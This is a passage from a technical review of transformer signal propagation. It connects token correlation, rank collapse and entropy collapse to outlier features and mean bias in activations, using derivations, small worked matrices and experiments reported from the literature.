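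Wu and colleagues showed that normalisation can prevent collapse by itself in attention-only networks, depending on the value weights, whereas Dong and colleagues had argued that it plays no role. The tokens still converge if the value matrices only rotate or reflect them, but other value matrices can keep the rank anywhere from one to full. Wu and colleagues constructed these examples specially, so their result doesn't show that normalisation helps with random weights.

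*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) proved that LayerNorm preserves exact rank under mild conditions, and that adding attention's output to the residual stream raises the exact rank of almost any input that lacks full rank. This is consistent with the toy model, where the differences between tokens never vanish and the matrix can keep full rank even at a token correlation of 0.998.

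Dropout, which sets a random fraction of the activations to zero during training and scales up the rest, has a more direct effect. The zeros fall in different places for different tokens, so tokens that receive the same vector from attention end up with slightly different versions of it. Kedia and colleagues showed that the correlation then settles at a value below 1. In the toy model, this value is 1 minus the dropout rate, or 0.90 for 10% dropout. But the differences dropout adds are random, so a lower correlation doesn't mean the network has kept more information about each token. The effect also disappears after training, when dropout is switched off.

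Feed-forward layers can make tokens more alike as well. A common version uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since the results are never negative, even unrelated inputs produce outputs that partly point the same way. Without dropout, Kedia and colleagues' formula for the correlation after a ReLU feed-forward block is

$$\rho_{\text{out}}=\frac1\pi+\frac{\rho}{2}+\Big(\frac12-\frac1\pi\Big)\rho^2$$

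This turns a correlation of 0 into 0.32 and one of 0.5 into 0.61. By this formula, the output is never less correlated than the input, although the paper credits the ReLU with reducing correlation. Correlation falls only when the block also has dropout, and at a dropout rate of 10% it falls only for inputs with a correlation above about 0.65.

Everett followed this shared part across layers. In blocks with a single weight matrix, the average outputs of different layers pointed partly the same way, with a correlation of 0.32, so their sum grew in proportion to depth. The usual feed-forward block has a second matrix after the ReLU, which points each layer's average output in a new random direction, so the sum grew only with about the square root of depth. In 512-layer networks, the mean direction accounted for essentially all of the representations' squared norm with one matrix, and 70% with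 two. A standard feed-forward block therefore limits the mean bias, but a deep network can still have a large one before any training.

### Vanishing gradients for queries and keys

High token correlation makes it difficult for attention to learn which tokens to weight most. The queries and keys determine the weights of an average over tokens, but if all the tokens are the same, the average is the same whatever the weights. Changing the queries or keys then has no effect on the output, so their gradients are zero. Noci and colleagues' proof of this result assumes uniform attention.

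They also derived what happens before full collapse. For n tokens of fixed size with random normal coordinates, the expected squared gradients of the attention output with respect to the query weights and value weights follow

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\Big\|^2\propto(1-\rho)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_V}\Big\|^2\propto 1+(n-1)\rho$$

The result for the keys is the same as for the queries. As the correlation between tokens rises from 0.10 to 0.78, the squared query gradient falls by about 94%, and the squared value gradient grows about sevenfold in a sequence of 100 tokens.

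This imbalance may be one reason transformers usually train better with Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight. In a German-to-English translation test, a Post-Norm transformer scored 31.4 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) with plain gradient descent and 35.4 with Adam. Noci and colleagues removed the normalisation and scaled the branches by 1/√L, which raised the score for gradient descent to 32.8. Multiplying the attention scores by a constant, to strengthen the query and key gradients, raised it to 35.7. They changed several things at once, including the learning rate schedule, so it's hard to say how much of Adam's advantage comes from this imbalance.

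### Entropy collapse

Attention can also fail by being too concentrated. In entropy collapse, each token attends to just one or a few others, and the attention weights have low entropy. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, showed that the initial size of the query and key weights determines which failure occurs. They write the standard deviation of the attention scores as b√(log n) for a sequence of n tokens. For very long sequences and tokens of unit size, the critical value of b is

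$$b_c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

or about 1.41 for unrelated tokens. Below this value, attention spreads over the whole sequence, and a single layer without a skip connection maps all the tokens to the same direction. Above it, a few tokens receive most of the attention. The sum of a token's squared attention weights, which is near 0 when attention is spread out and 1 when it goes to a single token, becomes 1 − b_c/b. In sequences of realistic length, the change is gradual and begins at about half the critical value.

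Concentrated attention keeps tokens distinct, but the random initial weights determine which tokens receive that attention, and training then becomes unstable. Skip connections can counteract rank collapse but not entropy collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore recommend starting with small query and key weights and sufficiently strong skip connections. They tested this on a 60-layer BERT-style model, with two initialisations from each regime. The models that began in rank collapse or entropy collapse failed to train, as predicted.

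They also examined removing the shared part directly by subtracting the average over tokens from attention's output. In theory, this prevents rank collapse without concentrating attention. In preliminary experiments, a 30-layer model with this change trained in settings where ordinary attention failed.

Giorlandino and Goldt's theory covers models in which every token attends to the whole sequence. Under a causal mask, the earliest tokens average over very few tokens, so they do not collapse with the rest. Giorlandino and Goldt expect collapse mainly among later tokens in long sequences. An average correlation over all positions could therefore hide a collapse near the end.

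### After training begins

Nearly all of this theory describes networks with random weights, whereas outlier features arise in training. Its assumptions can fail as soon as training begins. Giorlandino and Goldt found that query and key gradients vanish under uniform attention in very long sequences, even if the tokens are distinct, which would seem to rule out learning in the regime they recommend. According to them, the result stops applying after the first training step, which changes the token embeddings through the skip connections and so breaks the symmetry between tokens that the calculation requires.

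Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested the vanishing-gradient result in small trained models with 12 or 24 Pre-Norm layers. They trained the models normally for 1,500 steps, then gradually reduced the skip connections to 2% of their strength. The models' loss rose to about 7.6, roughly what one would get by predicting tokens from their overall frequencies alone. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the query and key gradients were below 10⁻⁶ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy ones. None recovered in 4,000 more steps of training, but all 18 recovered their rank when Hofmann and Mäder gradually restored the skip connections. This is good evidence that the gradient result can hold after training has begun, although engineers don't normally weaken skip connections this way.

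Hofmann and Mäder also ran an experiment closer to ordinary training. They left the skip connections intact in eight 24-layer models and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. The rank fell below their threshold for collapse within ten steps. The query and key gradients remained much larger than in the networks with weakened skips, and all eight models recovered their rank without intervention. A learning rate that is too high can therefore reduce rank even when the skip connections are intact. They measured stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, after subtracting the average token. A low value means that tokens differ mainly along one direction, which is not the same as a token correlation near 1.

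In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer Post-Norm language model with a high learning rate of 0.01. Early in training, token correlation also rose towards 1 while the variance of the activations grew, and the run diverged. Multiplying each branch by 1/(2L), or about 0.04, reversed both changes. The 1/√L scale of Noci and colleagues would be much larger, at about 0.29. Kedia and colleagues also concluded that Post-Norm needs a branch scale proportional to 1/L to keep gradients within bounds, although they used larger scales in practice.

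Growing variance is dangerous under Post-Norm because normalisation divides gradients by the standard deviation of its input. The experiment doesn't establish whether variance drives correlation or the reverse, since smaller branches could reduce both. A good initial scale was not always enough, as a 96-layer model with scaled branches still diverged later in training at a high learning rate unless Trochelmann and colleagues also penalised large variance.

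Some predictions made at initialisation hold after training. Kedia and colleagues found that activation variance in a 48-layer Pre-Norm model still grew linearly with depth after 100,000 training steps, as their formulas predicted. But this result concerns the size of the activations, not the similarity between tokens.

Token similarity is harder to interpret after training. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (Masumura and Taki, 2025) found that the most common cosine similarity between tokens in a trained GPT-2 Medium was 1 in both layer 12 and layer 24. Either repeated averaging or a few coordinates much larger than the rest, as in matrix A, could produce this.

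The theory also doesn't explain why shared content gathers in a few coordinates. Random weights favour no coordinate, so the shared vector that builds up with depth is spread across all of them.

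## Why might correlated tokens produce outlier features?

Correlated tokens are similar rows of the activation matrix, while outlier features are columns with unusually large values. He et al. linked the two with an equation that holds for any activation matrix at any point in training. It shows that similar tokens allow outlier features but do not guarantee them. A later account attributes most of the largest values in a trained model to mean bias, the part of the activations that all tokens share.

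### One total, counted two ways

The equation comes from a rule about the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of a square matrix. Swapping the order of two matrices in a product doesn't change the trace. Moving the first Xᵀ in the product XᵀXXᵀX to the end therefore gives

$$\mathrm{Tr}(X^\top X\,X^\top X)=\mathrm{Tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)$$

Both XᵀX and XXᵀ are symmetric, and the trace of a symmetric matrix's square is the sum of its squared entries. So the squared inner products between coordinates have the same total as those between tokens.

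Kurtosis makes up part of the coordinate side. The j-th diagonal entry of XᵀX is n times the squared size of column j, or n sⱼ². Kurtosis ignores the overall scale, so we can rescale X until its mean squared entry is 1. The squared diagonal entries then add up to n²d times the kurtosis, and the equation becomes

$$n^2d\;\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

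The second term on the left is large when different coordinates rise and fall together across tokens. The right-hand side covers every pair of tokens, including each token with itself.

Four small matrices, each with two tokens and two coordinates, show how the terms trade off. All have a mean squared entry of 1.

| Matrix | Token 1 | Token 2 | Kurtosis | n²d × kurtosis | Off-diagonal coordinate terms | Token terms |
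|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| D | (√2, 0) | (√2, 0) | 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| E | (√2, 0) | (0, √2) | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| F | (√2, 0) | (−√2, 0) | 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

In both C and D, the two tokens are identical, so rank collapse is complete. But C has no outlier feature, while D has the highest kurtosis possible with two coordinates. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns C into D without changing any inner product between tokens. Any measure of token similarity therefore has the same value for both matrices, so token similarity alone can't explain why a network ends up with D.

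The tokens in E are orthogonal, and the total is only 8. Kurtosis can't fall below 1, and even at that minimum it accounts for the whole total. Rotating the axes doesn't produce outliers, because XᵀX is a multiple of the identity matrix and stays the same under any rotation. Correlated tokens make outliers possible in this example because kurtosis can rise above 1 only if the total exceeds 8.

For n tokens of equal length, the total is n²d² at full rank collapse and nd² when the tokens are all at right angles to each other. With 128 tokens, collapse makes it 128 times larger. He and colleagues argue that a larger total tends to raise kurtosis, but acknowledge that the argument isn't fully rigorous, because the off-diagonal terms can grow instead, as they do in C. The choice of optimiser seems to matter, because when they trained with rotated optimisers, the off-diagonal terms made up nearly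 all of the total and kurtosis stayed low.

### A ceiling on kurtosis

The equation also leads to a firmer result, which He and colleagues do not state. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of XᵀX, and the eigenvalues themselves add up to nd. By the definition of the participation ratio, PR, the right-hand side therefore equals n²d²/PR. Dividing the whole equation by n²d² gives

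$$\frac{\mathrm{Kurt}(X)}{d}+\frac{1}{n^2d^2}\sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}$$

The middle term can't be negative, so

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X)\le\frac{d}{\mathrm{PR}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \mathrm{PR}\le\frac{d}{\mathrm{Kurt}(X)}$$

Here PR is computed without subtracting the mean. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes the participation ratio as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. d/Kurt is a similar count of large columns. The inequality therefore means activations concentrated in a few coordinates can't vary along more than a few directions.

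In He and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model, which has 2,048 coordinates, kurtosis peaked at over 1,000 in the most extreme layer, so that layer's participation ratio was at most 2,048/1,000, or about 2. In their 7-billion-parameter model, which has 4,096 coordinates, kurtosis averaged over 600 across layers, so at least one layer had a participation ratio below 7.

The inequality makes low rank necessary for very high kurtosis, but matrix C shows that low rank is not sufficient. Its participation ratio is 1, which would allow a kurtosis of 2, but its kurtosis is 1.

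The inequality doesn't carry over to other kinds of effective rank. Roy and Vetterli's formula uses entropy, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* notes that entropy-based measures are more sensitive than the participation ratio to the tail of many small directions. The inequality also fails if one removes the mean first. Matrix A, the earlier example with a column of values near 9, has a kurtosis of 3.96, which limits its uncentred participation ratio to 1.01, but its centred participation ratio is 2.08. A paper that reports a kurtosis of 1,000 and a centred rank of 20 for the same layer may therefore be correct.

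A low participation ratio doesn't always mean that tokens are alike, either, as matrix B showed with its single enormous value. If all the tokens have the same length, no single token can dominate in this way, and the average squared cosine between different tokens must be at least

$$\frac{n\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)/d-1}{n-1}$$

which is close to Kurt/d for a long sequence. With 2,048 coordinates and a kurtosis of 1,000, that is about 0.49, so the root-mean-square cosine is at least about 0.70. He and colleagues measured these kurtosis values on the output of the normalisation layer, where tokens have similar lengths unless the learned scaling changes them a lot. Their most extreme layer must therefore have had strongly correlated tokens, at least in the sense that most cosines were far from zero.

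Matrix F shows why the sign of the cosine needs a separate check. Its two tokens point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, and average to zero. F has the same kurtosis as D, and both have a participation ratio of 1. Squaring the inner products removes their signs, so the equation can't distinguish tokens that share one direction from tokens that point in opposite directions along the same line. Only D meets signal propagation theory's definition of rank collapse.

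*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a related pattern in trained models using principal component analysis, which removes the mean and then ranks directions by how much variance they explain. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose largest activations reached about 8,000, one or two directions were enough to explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. Activations in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model peaked at only 30–40, in the final layers, and these models needed hundreds of directions at every depth. This fits the inequality but isn't a direct test of it. Values in the thousands probably include massive activations, which can remain after the mean is removed and dominate the variance even when they occur on very few tokens.

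### A shared vector in a random direction

Suppose that tokens become alike but nothing favours any coordinate. He and colleagues worked out how much kurtosis to expect in this case. They give every token a shared random vector v and a private random vector u:

$$X_{\alpha j}=\sqrt{1-\rho}\;u_{\alpha j}+\sqrt{\rho}\;v_j$$

All the entries of u and v are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the token correlation. In a long sequence, the private parts average out to the same size in every column, and their cross terms with v nearly cancel. The mean square of column j is then close to (1 − ρ) + ρvⱼ². Its average is 1 whatever the value of ρ. To find the average of its square, one needs only that vⱼ² averages 1 and vⱼ⁴ averages 3:

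$$(1-\rho)^2+2\rho(1-\rho)+3\rho^2=1+2\rho^2$$

In a wide layer, this is also approximately the kurtosis. More correlation raises the kurtosis even without training, but only to 1.5 at a correlation of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.8 and 3 at full rank collapse. In trained transformers, kurtosis reaches the hundreds.

The ceiling of 3 is the kurtosis of a random direction. Once all the tokens are identical, kurtosis depends only on how unequal the entries of the shared vector are, and the entries of a wide normal vector are only moderately unequal. With 768 coordinates, the largest entry is typically about five times the median in absolute value. By contrast, a kurtosis of 1,000 in a layer with 2,048 coordinates requires at least one coordinate to hold about 49% of the total squared activation. The probability that a shared vector in a random direction would have such a coordinate is below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

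He and colleagues say that their proposition describes very wide networks at initialisation and leaves a gap between theory and practice. They also cite theoretical results showing that activations in other networks become more heavy-tailed with depth, even before training. In ReLU networks, for example, kurtosis can grow exponentially with depth. Depth may therefore make large values more likely as well as making inputs more alike. However, newly initialised transformers don't have outlier features, so something in training must push the shared vector towards a few coordinates.

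The proposition is nonetheless a useful baseline. If a layer has high token correlation and a kurtosis of 2 or 3, its shared vector could point in a random direction, and the layer gives no evidence that the network treats some coordinates differently. Correlation alone can't explain a kurtosis of 100.

### How much of the activations is shared

Research on training in four-bit formats has led to a more specific account, in which mean bias causes most of the largest activations. Let μ be the average of the n token vectors. Each token is then μ plus a residual, the part in which it differs from the average. The residuals sum to zero, so the total squared size of X splits exactly into a part from the mean and a part from the residuals. The ratio R compares the size of the mean part with the whole:

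$$R=\frac{\sqrt n\,\|\mu\|}{\|X\|_F}$$

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the average token and ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X. R is 0 if the tokens average to zero and 1 if they are all identical. Its square is the fraction of the total squared activation that comes from the mean.

R is closely related to token correlation. The squared length of an average of n vectors is the average of all n² inner products between them. If we again rescale X so that its mean squared entry is 1, the sum of all squared entries is nd, and therefore

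$$R^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\frac{\langle x_\alpha,x_\beta\rangle}{d}$$

So R² is the average inner product between tokens, divided by d. When the tokens have equal lengths and the sequence is long, R² nearly equals the average token correlation. In the toy model of a transformer with skip connections, correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.78 over five layers, so the mean's share of the squared activation rises from about 10% to 78%.

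He and colleagues sometimes report token correlation as a plain average, which corresponds to R², and sometimes as a root mean square, which corresponds to the right-hand side of their equation. The two can differ greatly if some tokens point in opposite directions. For example, matrix F has an R of 0, even though all its squared cosines are 1.

A high R does guarantee low rank. The average of squared numbers is never less than the square of their average, so 1/PR is at least R⁴. If R is 0.9, the participation ratio is at most about 1.5, however many coordinates the layer has, and the ceiling on kurtosis is at least about 66% of its maximum, d. A strong shared mean therefore removes most of the limit that varied tokens would place on outliers.

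R also separates outlier features from massive activations better than kurtosis does. Matrices A and B both have a kurtosis of about 4, the highest possible with four coordinates. But R² is 0.995 in A, where every token has a large third coordinate, and 0.25 in B, where only one of the four tokens does. If a single token holds nearly all of the squared activation in a sequence of n tokens, R² is about 1/n, which is negligible for long sequences.

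### The mean in trained models

In Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the average token was closely aligned with the top singular direction, the direction that carries the most squared activation. The cosine between them was near 0.99. One singular value was much larger than the rest, and almost all tokens lay on the same side when projected onto the mean. This pattern was already visible in the first layer at training step 10,000. It was stronger by step 170,000, when it was especially sharp in layer 27, a deep layer.

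The cosine of 0.99 is limited evidence by itself, because the mean has to lie close to the top singular direction when it holds most of the squared activation. A single massive activation can also align the two, since one very large token pulls both the mean and the top direction towards itself, as in matrix B. The projections are better evidence because they show that the top direction reflects something most tokens have in common. They also rule out an arrangement like matrix F, where half the tokens would have projections of the opposite sign.

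The most direct evidence for this account comes from the largest 0.1% of activation entries, which matter most when choosing the scale for a four-bit format. Each entry is the sum of its column's mean and a residual. In the deep layers, the residuals dominated these entries early in training, but late in training the entries were about 95% mean-driven. Subtracting the mean at step 170,000 visibly reduced the number of extreme values in the first layer and, more strongly, in layer 27. This mean-driven structure was much weaker in the gradients of the layers' outputs.

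This shift doesn't show when the first outliers appeared. Every matrix has a largest 0.1% of entries, even a matrix of normally distributed random numbers with no outlier features. Early in training, many of those entries may be the tail of an ordinary distribution. The finding fits Dong and colleagues' observation that large values move between coordinates early in training and later settle in a fixed set, because residuals can be large in different places for different tokens, whereas a large mean repeatedly puts large values in the same columns. But Dong and colleagues didn't separate the mean from the residuals, so this shift and the settling they observed may not be the same event.

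The shared part is also large outside Qwen3. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged each vocabulary item's vectors over many contexts, then compared these averages with their common centre. With depth, the centre became about 11 times longer in GPT-2, rising from 35 to 379, and about 17 times longer in Gemma-2, where it went from 25 to 424. In GPT-2, the typical distance between an item's average and the centre was about 0.8 times the centre's length in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times in the last. In Gemma-2, this ratio started above 1.0 and settled at 0.6–0.7.

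If every vocabulary item lay at the typical distance, these figures would give an R² of about 0.6 in GPT-2's early and middle layers, 0.9 in its last layer, and 0.7 in Gemma-2's deeper layers. R² is probably lower for individual tokens, because averaging over contexts removes some of the differences between tokens. The mean would still be a substantial part of the activations, and it grows with depth in a similar way to the shared vector in the toy model.

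He and colleagues tested whether centring the activations changes their kurtosis curves and found no qualitative difference. This does not contradict the mean-bias account, because they centred each token across its coordinates, as LayerNorm does. In a layer with 768 coordinates, an outlier of size 9 adds only about 0.01 to that average, so subtracting the average hardly changes the outlier. Testing the account requires subtracting each column's average across tokens. In matrix A, this reduces the size of the third column from 9.03 to 0.26 and the kurtosis from 3.96 to 1.15.

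### The tail theorem

The mean-bias account includes a theorem on how much a shared mean increases the number of very large entries. Choose a token at random and look at its value in column j. Let mⱼ be the column's mean and τⱼ the standard deviation of its residuals. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the probability that the value exceeds a threshold t in size is

$$P(|X_{\alpha j}|>t)\approx Q\Big(\frac{t-|m_j|}{\tau_j}\Big)+Q\Big(\frac{t+|m_j|}{\tau_j}\Big)$$

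where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is greater than x. Without the mean, the probability would be 2Q(t/τⱼ). For thresholds far above the mean, the ratio of the two is approximately

$$\frac{t}{2(t-|m_j|)}\exp\Big(\frac{2t|m_j|-m_j^2}{2\tau_j^2}\Big)$$

Because of the exponential, even a moderate mean has a large effect. Suppose a column's mean is 3 standard deviations and the threshold is 5. A value then passes the threshold if it is more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, which happens for about 2.3% of tokens. With a mean of zero, fewer than one in a million would pass. The mean makes passing about 40,000 times more likely. The approximate formula overestimates this as 45,000 because the threshold isn't very far above the mean.

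The comparison keeps the spread of the residuals fixed. This is the right choice for studying what happens after subtracting the mean, and splitting the mean off before rounding did reduce the loss from four-bit training. But fixing the spread gives the column with a mean far more total squared activation than the column without one. In the example, a zero-mean column with the same root-mean-square size would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 and would pass the threshold on 11% of tokens, not 2.3%. So the theorem doesn't show that a shared mean produces extreme values more readily than an equally large spread would. Evidence for that part of the account has to come from the measured split between mean and residuals in trained models.

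The theorem also assumes that each column's residuals are normally distributed, which would be a poor description of a column that contains massive activations. It doesn't require different tokens to be independent. Its calculation of the spread adds the contributions of the singular directions separately and leaves out the terms for how they vary together. These terms were small in a check on real activations, with a median relative contribution of 0.6% and a 95th percentile of 3.6%.

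Two further assumptions concern the mean itself. It must be much larger than the spread, and nearly all of it must come from the top singular direction. Under the second assumption,

$$m_j\approx\frac{\sigma_1\beta_1}{\sqrt n}\,v_{1j}$$

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, and v₁ⱼ is the j-th entry of the top singular direction. β₁ measures how similar the tokens' components along that direction are. It is 1 if all tokens have the same component, and 0 if the components sum to zero.

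### Why only a few coordinates?

Everything in that formula except v₁ⱼ is the same for all columns, so v₁ⱼ determines which columns become outliers. In matrices C and D, σ₁ is 2 and β₁ is 1, but the top direction is (0.71, 0.71) in C and (1, 0) in D. The formula correctly gives column means of 1 and 1 in C, and √2 and 0 in D. But the theorem takes v₁ⱼ as given, so it can't explain why a network would arrive at one matrix rather than the other.

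The same problem appears at a realistic width, such as in a layer with 1,024 coordinates, an R² of 0.8 and residuals that have the same spread in every column. If the mean has equal size in every coordinate, all the columns are the same size and kurtosis is 1. If one coordinate instead holds half of the mean's squared length and the rest is spread evenly, that column is 26 times the size of each of the others and kurtosis is about 164. The average inner product between tokens is the same in both cases.

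Mean bias therefore explains the sign and persistence of outlier features better than correlation alone does. It fits the outlier coordinates that Nrusimha and colleagues plotted, whose averages were far from zero, and it explains how a column can be large on nearly every token. But a network's tokens could have just as much in common without producing outlier features. Something must also align the shared vector with a few of the axes, and the leading candidate is a diagonal optimiser such as Adam.

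## Do outliers and token correlation rise together in training runs?

Outliers and token correlation usually rise together in language models trained with Adam. The main evidence is a run in which He and colleagues recorded both. Their model had 1.2 billion parameters, 24 Pre-Norm layers and 2,048 coordinates. They trained it on about 4.2 billion tokens of Languini Books, a dataset of book text, using AdamW, a common variant of Adam that handles weight decay separately. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 1.5% of steps and then declined linearly.

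Kurtosis and average token correlation were measured in each layer, after normalisation. Layer 2 had the most extreme outliers and was also closest to rank collapse, with kurtosis peaking at over 1,000 and average token correlation at over 0.8. Layers with higher kurtosis tended to have higher correlation, and within a layer the two peaked at similar training steps. The evidence is a set of plotted curves, with no statistic for how closely they agree.

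The comparison between layers is more informative than the timing. All the layers share one learning rate schedule, which could make correlation and kurtosis both rise early in training and fall later, even if they were otherwise unrelated. But the schedule can't explain why the same layer was the worst on both measures.

### How much agreement is guaranteed?

The trace identity guarantees some of this agreement, because tokens of similar length can have very high kurtosis only if many of their cosines are far from zero. The identity doesn't determine the signs of those cosines, so it also allows tokens to point in opposite directions along one line. The average cosine in layer 2 was above 0.8, which shows that the tokens mostly pointed the same way.

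High token correlation doesn't guarantee high kurtosis. SOAP and Shampoo produced higher token correlations than Adam and AdaFactor but much lower kurtosis. The link between the two measures therefore applies to diagonal optimisers, not to transformers in general.

Layers with mild outliers provide a better test, because the identity requires little correlation in them. He and colleagues trained a second 1.2-billion-parameter model with their Outlier Protected block, which removes the usual normalisation layers and scales down the branches. Its kurtosis reached only about 20, which requires a root-mean-square cosine of just 0.10. The layers with more similar tokens still had higher kurtosis.

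### Scaling down the branches

If similar tokens encourage outliers, keeping tokens distinct should reduce outliers. He et al. tested this by multiplying the output of every sub-block in their 1.2-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model by a number β, which started at 0.1 and could change during training. Token correlation fell, and peak kurtosis was about ten times lower. The largest improvements were in the early layers. Perplexity was 0.2 worse than the standard model's 13.9.

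Noci and colleagues had shown that small branches keep tokens distinct at initialisation. The new result is that this benefit lasted through training, even though the optimiser could increase β.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison in six-layer, 130-million-parameter models trained on code. The table gives peak values at the input to the second block, averaged over three random seeds. Token correlation here is a root mean square, and activation size is the root mean square of all entries.

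| Model | Kurtosis | Token correlation | Activation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pre-Norm | 132 | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Pre-Norm with scaled branches | 46 | 0.47 | 3.97 |

All three quantities fell, so this experiment can't show which of them matters. Scaling the branches may also act like a lower learning rate. Adam still changes the weights by about the same amount at each step, but with β at 0.1, that change has a tenth of its usual effect on the residual stream. Lower learning rates also reduced kurtosis in He and colleagues' experiments, so the tenfold reduction can't be attributed to token correlation alone.

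### Changing attention and the activation function

Another way to keep tokens distinct is to make each token attend more to itself. Value-SkipInit does this by replacing the matrix of attention weights, A, with

$$\alpha I+\beta A$$

where I is the identity matrix. Each token then keeps α times its own value vector and receives only β times the usual weighted average.

A simple case shows why this should help. Suppose tokens of equal length have a correlation of 0.10, attention is uniform over a long sequence, and the value weights only rotate the vectors. Ordinary attention then gives every token the same output, so the outputs have a correlation of 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the correlation rises only to 0.14.

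He and colleagues fixed α at 1 and trained 130-million-parameter Pre-Norm models with several values of β. Smaller β values led to lower kurtosis during the first 20,000 steps, averaged over five seeds. They had scaled down the feed-forward branches to make the effect of attention easier to see, so the effect could differ in size in an ordinary model.

They then scaled down the attention branches instead and changed the feed-forward activation function. They used LeakyReLU, which outputs the larger of x and sx, where s is a slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives the ordinary ReLU, and a slope of 1 would give a straight line. In an untrained network, functions closer to a straight line keep inputs more distinct, so larger slopes should lead to fewer outliers, and they mostly did.

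ReLU was the exception. In the later layers of the untrained models, it gave the highest token correlations of any slope, as expected. Everett also found that untrained networks with narrow feed-forward layers preserved less gradient rank with ReLU than with GELU or SiLU, two smoother activation functions. During training, however, ReLU had the lowest token correlations of any slope He and colleagues tested, and its kurtosis was lower than the trend for the other slopes would suggest.

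This exception is some of the best evidence for the link, because kurtosis followed the correlations that developed during training even where these contradicted the ranking at initialisation. He and colleagues suggest that ReLU behaves differently because neurons that output zero receive no gradient. They didn't test this, and changing which weights receive gradients could affect correlation and kurtosis separately.

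### Activation size as an alternative explanation

It was suggested earlier that outliers come from activations growing too large overall. In *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. In their largest image model, the average absolute activation in the later blocks had become large by the end of training. They prevented this with layer-scale, which multiplies each branch by a learned vector, and they started these vectors at zero.

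Wortsman and colleagues tried several changes to prevent divergence in simulated eight-bit training of a smaller CLIP model. Only layer-scale worked; clipping the gradients and normalising the queries and keys did not. But they measured only the average size of the activations, not how unequal the columns were or how similar the tokens were. Scaling the branches reduced all three in the 130-million-parameter models, so the success of layer-scale doesn't show that activation size caused the divergence.

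A comparison by He and colleagues separates activation size from token correlation more clearly. They trained eight variants of their 130-million-parameter model, differing mainly in where they placed normalisation, and recorded peak kurtosis, token correlation and activation size at the input to the second block. The variants rank in nearly the same order by token correlation as by kurtosis (rank correlation 0.90), but the rank correlation between activation size and kurtosis is only 0.08.

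Two of the variants had the same peak activation size, 4.38, but one had a peak kurtosis of 64 and the other 12. The variant with the higher kurtosis also had the higher token correlation, 0.37 compared with 0.29. In another comparison, a Post-Norm model had smaller activations than the Outlier Protected model in every block except the first, yet its kurtosis was much higher.

These results are good evidence against overall size as a general explanation. Growth shared by all the columns wouldn't raise kurtosis anyway. But the results come from only eight small models, measured at a single layer, and moving the normalisation layers changes more than token correlation.

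Size and token correlation sometimes rise together, as they did in Trochelmann and colleagues' Post-Norm run. Measuring outliers in that run wouldn't have shown which of the two mattered more.

### Weaker outliers in image models

The outliers were much milder when He and colleagues trained a vision transformer to classify images. This type of model divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Theirs had 12 Pre-Norm blocks and 768 coordinates, and they trained it with AdamW for 150 epochs (passes over the data) on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

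The Pre-Norm model's average kurtosis across layers peaked at around 20 and then fell sharply. By the end of training, it was lower than in a vision transformer built from Outlier Protected blocks, whose kurtosis had peaked at about 4.5. Adding layer-scale to the Pre-Norm model brought its peak below 4.5 and raised test accuracy from 78.7% to 79.3%. So scaling down the branches reduced outliers here too, this time without hurting performance.

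He and colleagues conclude that neither the transformer architecture nor AdamW can explain the difference between image and language models. Their image and language runs differed in data, task and training schedule, so it's hard to say what does. They report kurtosis for the vision transformers but not token correlation, so we can't tell whether the patches were less alike or similar patches produced fewer outliers.

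Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, found that transformers trained on data other than language also represent different inputs as unexpectedly close in direction. If the image patches in He and colleagues' models were similarly close, then high correlation produced much weaker outliers in images than in text. Testing this would require measuring token correlation and outliers in the same vision transformer.

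Research on vision transformers also uses "outlier" to mean an individual patch with an unusually long vector. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that these long vectors appear after feed-forward layers when a small set of neurons becomes active. These outliers are large rows of the activation matrix rather than large columns, so they are not evidence that a vision transformer has outlier features.

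He and colleagues also trained a simpler network, with six Pre-Norm feed-forward layers and no attention, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Each row of its activation matrix represented a whole image. With Adam, kurtosis reached about 40 in individual layers. Kurtosis was again related to the similarity between image representations, so the pattern doesn't depend on attention.

But outliers appeared in this network's residual stream only when He and colleagues first whitened the images, which removes the correlations between pixels and gives every direction the same variance. They describe whitened inputs as uncorrelated with each other. If similar inputs were enough to produce outliers, whitening should have made outliers less likely.

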